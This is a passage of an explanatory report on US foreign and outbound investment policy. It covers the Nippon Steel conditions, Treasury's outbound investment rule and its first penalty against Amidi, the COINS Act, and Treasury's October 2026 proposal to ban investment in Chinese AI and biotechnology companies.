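Unlike the golden share, the $11 billion commitment is the type of condition the memorandum favors, because it has an amount and a date. Hunton gives no end date for the President's veto powers or the rules on managers and directors, and notes the contrast with the memorandum's call to end open-ended agreements. Nippon Steel is from an allied country but still came under the lasting supervision that the administration had said it wanted to avoid.

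The Known Investor Program would probably not have helped Nippon Steel. CFIUS had studied the company for nine months before it sent the case to Biden, and much of the dispute was about American steel production and jobs, which more information about the buyer would not have settled. Still, few foreign purchases become an issue in a presidential election, and Hunton warns that the agreement may not reflect what most investors can expect.

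### Environmental reviews and trade agreements

The memorandum promised faster environmental reviews for investments above $1 billion. In a related step on 31 March 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an Investment Accelerator, an office that helps investors above the same threshold deal with federal regulation. The office can guide a company through an environmental review, but it cannot waive one that a statute requires.

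The administration has also used trade agreements for the same purpose, though they are not in the memorandum. In 2025 it obtained commitments on investment security in trade and investment agreements for the first time, according to CFIUS. CFIUS does not name the countries.

Some of them are probably in Southeast Asia. In the agreement announced in October 2025, Malaysia committed to cooperate with the United States on export controls and investment security, according to USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. JD Supra's *Trump Administration strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries* reports that Cambodia made a similar commitment on investment screening, and that Vietnam and Thailand agreed to cooperate in similar areas. This cooperation could help CFIUS trace Chinese money that reaches the United States through companies in other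 countries, if the partner governments share what they know about the companies' owners.

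## Limits on American investment in Chinese technology

The memorandum left the existing outbound investment rule in force while the administration reviewed whether to widen it. The rule stems from Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2023. He found that China's progress in technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber uses threatened national security, and that some American investments could worsen the threat. The concern extended beyond money because, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, American investors also bring prestige, management help, access to markets, and contacts with other investors and skilled staff.

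The order covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and names China, with Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes that these investments, unlike those under CFIUS, are not reviewed case by case. Investors must determine for themselves whether the rule bans a deal, requires them to report it or allows it without a report, and Treasury can penalise them if they get it wrong.

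### How the rule applies to a deal

Under the regulations that the U.S. Department of the Treasury published in November 2024, an investor has four questions to answer.

1. Is the investor a US person? The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. A foreign company that a US person controls is not itself a US person, but its owner must report its notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to stop its prohibited ones.
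2. Is the deal a covered transaction? Most ways of taking a stake count, including buying shares or convertible debt, making a loan that comes with a board seat or a share of profits, building a new business in China, and forming a joint venture. Joining a foreign investment fund can also count if the fund then invests in a covered company.
3. Is the target a covered foreign person? It must work on a listed technology and have ties to a country of concern, for example because it has its headquarters in China or because Chinese owners hold at least half of it. A company elsewhere also counts if it has a stake in such businesses and gets more than half of its revenue or profit from them, or does more than half of its spending through them.
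4. Is the deal notifiable or prohibited? The answer depends mainly on what the target develops or makes.

The rule applies only if the investor knows the relevant facts or would have learned them through a reasonable and diligent inquiry, so investors cannot avoid it by choosing not to ask.

For AI, the answer to the fourth question depends on the system's purpose and how much computing power was used to train it, and meeting one test is enough.

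| Test | Notifiable | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Such a use is one purpose of the design | Such a use is the only purpose of the design, or the developer intends it |
| Other uses | The developer intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | None |
| Computing operations in training | More than 10²³ | More than 10²⁵, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences |

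If a Chinese start-up develops a model that sorts customers' emails and trains it with fewer than 10²³ operations, an American fund can invest in the company without notifying the US government.

The chip tests also separate advanced products from ordinary ones. For example, investing in a company that makes 14-nanometre processors is prohibited, while investing in one that makes older, larger types is usually notifiable. Everything on the quantum list is prohibited. A notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the target is on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of companies under export restrictions.

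The main exceptions are:

- publicly traded securities, and shares in mutual funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds;
- a limited partner's stake in an investment fund, if it is no more than $2 million or the fund has promised not to use the money for covered deals;
- buying out all of a company's Chinese owners, so that it is no longer a covered foreign person;
- dealings between an American parent and its foreign subsidiary that maintain work the subsidiary was doing before 2 January 2025;
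- payments under commitments that were already binding on that date.

The first two apply only if the investor gets no rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. Treasury can also exempt a deal it finds to be in the national interest.

Investors must report a notifiable deal no later than 30 days after completing it, so the reporting requirement does not delay the deal. In the report, they explain the commercial reason for the investment and describe the target's technology and known customers. Treasury wanted this information partly to help it decide whether to change the rule.

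### Reports to Treasury and the first penalty

Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. When Treasury issued the rule, it estimated 318 a year, or more than 550 over the same period, so it received less than a fifth of what it expected. The estimate may have been too high. Investors may also have avoided these sectors or failed to report their deals.

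At least one deal is known to have gone unreported. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI and robots. Amidi, the parent of the organisation behind Plug and Play Tech Center, did not notify Treasury. Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000, as Newsroom America reported in *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* dates the penalty to July 2026 and the announcement to 7 October.

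Amidi's investment was legal, but Amidi paid a penalty of more than twice its value for failing to file a form. The maximum civil penalty is either twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $377,700 in 2025, according to *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025), so small investors can face a six-figure fine for even a tiny unreported stake. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the penalty advanced the America First Investment Policy, though Treasury was enforcing a rule that predates the policy.

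### The COINS Act

The COINS Act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Before then, a president could have ended the outbound programme without Congress. HSF Kramer (2026) saw the Act as a sign of bipartisan concern about American capital going to countries of concern.

The Act had no immediate effect on investors. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that Treasury must first write new regulations, which will extend the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while the Maduro regime remains in power. Congress gave Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, and authorised $150 million for the work, according to Mondaq.

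The Act covers five sectors. It keeps semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, and adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing. Treasury can set the technical limits in each sector. It can also add other technologies after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments, as Newsroom America noted in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Covington (2025) quotes a clause that allows Treasury to amend or end any part of the existing rule.

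### Treasury's proposal of October 2026

Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The current rule remains in force until Treasury finalizes the new one, which would not apply to past deals. Law firms disagree about how much would change. Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* calls the changes to the range of technologies and countries "modest", while WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes the proposal as a major expansion. WilmerHale's description fits better, at least for AI and biotechnology. The table also draws on *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China.

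| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Banned, notifiable or free, depending on use and training | Ban on investing in a covered company that develops any AI system |
| Biotechnology | Not a separate sector | Ban covering drugs, biofuels, gene sequencing, brain-computer interfaces and more |
| Chips | Ban on advanced types, notice for many others | Ban also covers high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips and optical parts for data centres; notice for all other chips |
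| Companies under Chinese influence | Chinese owners hold at least half, or the Chinese government can direct management | Any Chinese person, company or government body can direct management, by contract or otherwise |
| American executives at foreign companies | Must not direct a prohibited deal | Must also report any notifiable deal they direct |

For AI, Treasury would drop both the list of uses and the computing thresholds. Rhodium Group attributes this to the technology changing too quickly for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. Treasury now calls an AI system a "super intelligence system", or SI system, and defines it to include anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, drones, self-driving cars and industrial robots. Under these changes, an American fund could no longer invest in the start-up with the email model.

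Treasury's proposed biotechnology ban surprised Rhodium Group, which had expected Treasury to begin by asking for notifications to learn about the risks. The ban has few technical limits and would cover companies that use biological systems to make vaccines, antibodies and other medicines, as well as those that make toxins or explosives. Liu (2026) reported in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that licensing deals would remain legal. An American drugmaker could still buy the rights to a new medicine from a private Chinese laboratory, but not a stake in the laboratory.

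The broader definition of a covered company would make it harder to escape the rule by moving abroad. Manus AI, a Chinese start-up, moved its legal home to Singapore, and Treasury then struggled to justify reviewing an investment in it by the American firm Benchmark Capital. Under the broader definition, Treasury would also look at where a company does most of its business, wherever its formal headquarters are. Rhodium Group expects this definition to cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

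The proposal also adds the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies to the lists that turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one. A future list of biotechnology companies would have the same effect. The 1260H list would make little difference to AI investments, since those would be illegal anyway. It would matter more for ordinary chips, because an American investor could report a stake in a maker of older chips and go ahead unless the company or one of its affiliates was on the list.

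### The Noematrix investment under both versions

Under the current rule, Amidi is a US person and its Chinese fund is a foreign entity that it controls. The fund invested in Noematrix, a Chinese company that develops a listed type of AI. Noematrix's AI probably falls under the rule because it controls robots, though the announcement did not identify which test it met. The deal was therefore notifiable, and Amidi had until about 19 May 2025 to report it.

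The proposed rule would prohibit the deal regardless of the AI's purpose. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. Amidi's fund invested nearly twice that. If Treasury keeps the current duties of parent companies, Amidi would have to take all reasonable steps to stop its fund from investing, and filing a form on time would not help. Treasury can already force investors to undo a prohibited deal, so Amidi could lose the stake as well as pay a fine.

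### How the proposal compares with the memorandum

The memorandum named eight sectors for new or wider limits. The proposal lists five of them: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and hypersonics. It does not list aerospace, advanced manufacturing or directed energy as separate sectors, but it would still cover parts of aerospace and advanced manufacturing because its definition of an AI system includes drones and industrial robots. A Chinese company that makes conventional aircraft parts without developing AI would be unaffected, unless it fell under another listed technology.

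The proposal follows the memorandum less closely on types of investment. The memorandum asked officials to consider covering private equity, venture capital, greenfield projects and corporate expansions, but the rule already applied to all of these. Covering listed securities would have been new, but the proposal still leaves out stock purchases. Pension funds and university endowments could therefore keep holding shares in a listed Chinese AI company, unless sanctions or the separate orders on Chinese military companies' securities forbid it. If an endowment buys a private stake in such a company directly, the current rule applies to it as to any other US person. If it invests through an American fund, the fund has to comply.

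### Whether the memorandum or Congress drove the change

Most of the evidence points to Congress as the main source of the proposed changes. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act* describes them as "based on direction from Congress". The proposal came 20 months after the memorandum but only ten months after the Act, which set the deadline and required Treasury to extend the rules to hypersonics, high-performance computing, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Rhodium Group calls the Act a "forcing function" and gives much of the credit to the House Select Committee on China.

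But Treasury, rather than Congress, made the proposal as strict as it is. A chart by Pillsbury shows that the Act lists AI systems under both bans and notifications, so Treasury could have kept the two tiers. Treasury also chose to add biotechnology, which was on the memorandum's list but not among the Act's five sectors. Wiley notes that this choice aligns with the memorandum. Trump could have ordered the same changes without the Act, but he had not done so by the time it passed. Congress therefore better explains why there is a new rule, while the administration's own policy better explains the rule's breadth. The memorandum may have influenced that breadth less than Bessent did. Rhodium Group describes him as playing a critical role in AI policy.

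### Objections to the proposal

The ban on AI investments would treat a company that makes targeting software for the Chinese army like one that makes a translation app. Almost any technology company may soon develop something that counts as an AI system, so the ban could cover much of China's private technology industry. Treasury would also learn less, because investors would mostly stop making the AI deals they once had to report, and those reports were meant to show the government where American money was going.

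The biotechnology ban raises similar problems because it covers ordinary medicines. MichBio, a Michigan trade association, says the proposal raises questions about international partnerships and financing. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that investors would need more substantial compliance programmes.

Another concern is that European drug companies could keep buying stakes in Chinese laboratories while their American rivals could not. The new reporting duty might also make foreign companies see American executives as a liability. Rhodium Group expects Washington to respond by pressing its trading partners to adopt similar limits.

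The effect of these limits depends on whether other investors can replace American ones. If a Chinese company needs only cash, it can get it from a European or Gulf fund, and the ban mostly hurts Americans. Biden's order assumed that American investors also bring contacts and expertise that are harder to replace. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies similarly told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". That argument is strong for a venture capital firm that helps run a young AI company but weaker for a passive investor in a biofuel plant, and the proposal barely distinguishes between them.

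Treasury could still narrow the rule after reading the comments. It also has a diplomatic reason to be careful, since the United States and China have extended their trade truce only into January 2027 and Beijing is developing its own outbound restrictions.

### Tax, audits, share structures and pensions

The memorandum's last group of directives would make Chinese investments less attractive without banning them. Only the pension directive requires officials to publish a document, so they could finish or drop the other work without announcing it.

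The White House blamed the 1984 tax treaty with China and China's entry into the World Trade Organization for the loss of American industry. Ending the treaty could raise taxes on income that flows between the two countries.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act already allows regulators to stop American trading in a company's shares if they cannot inspect its auditor.

In the recommendation on listed companies, the Attorney General must consider whether their accounts can be audited, how well they are overseen and whether there is evidence of fraud. The recommendation could strengthen the case against the offshore structures through which many Chinese companies sell shares, but it could not remove a company from an exchange.

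The Secretary of Labor's new standards would apply to private employers' pension plans under the 1974 law. They would not bind state pension funds or university endowments, even though Trump singled out universities for supporting foreign adversaries with their investments.
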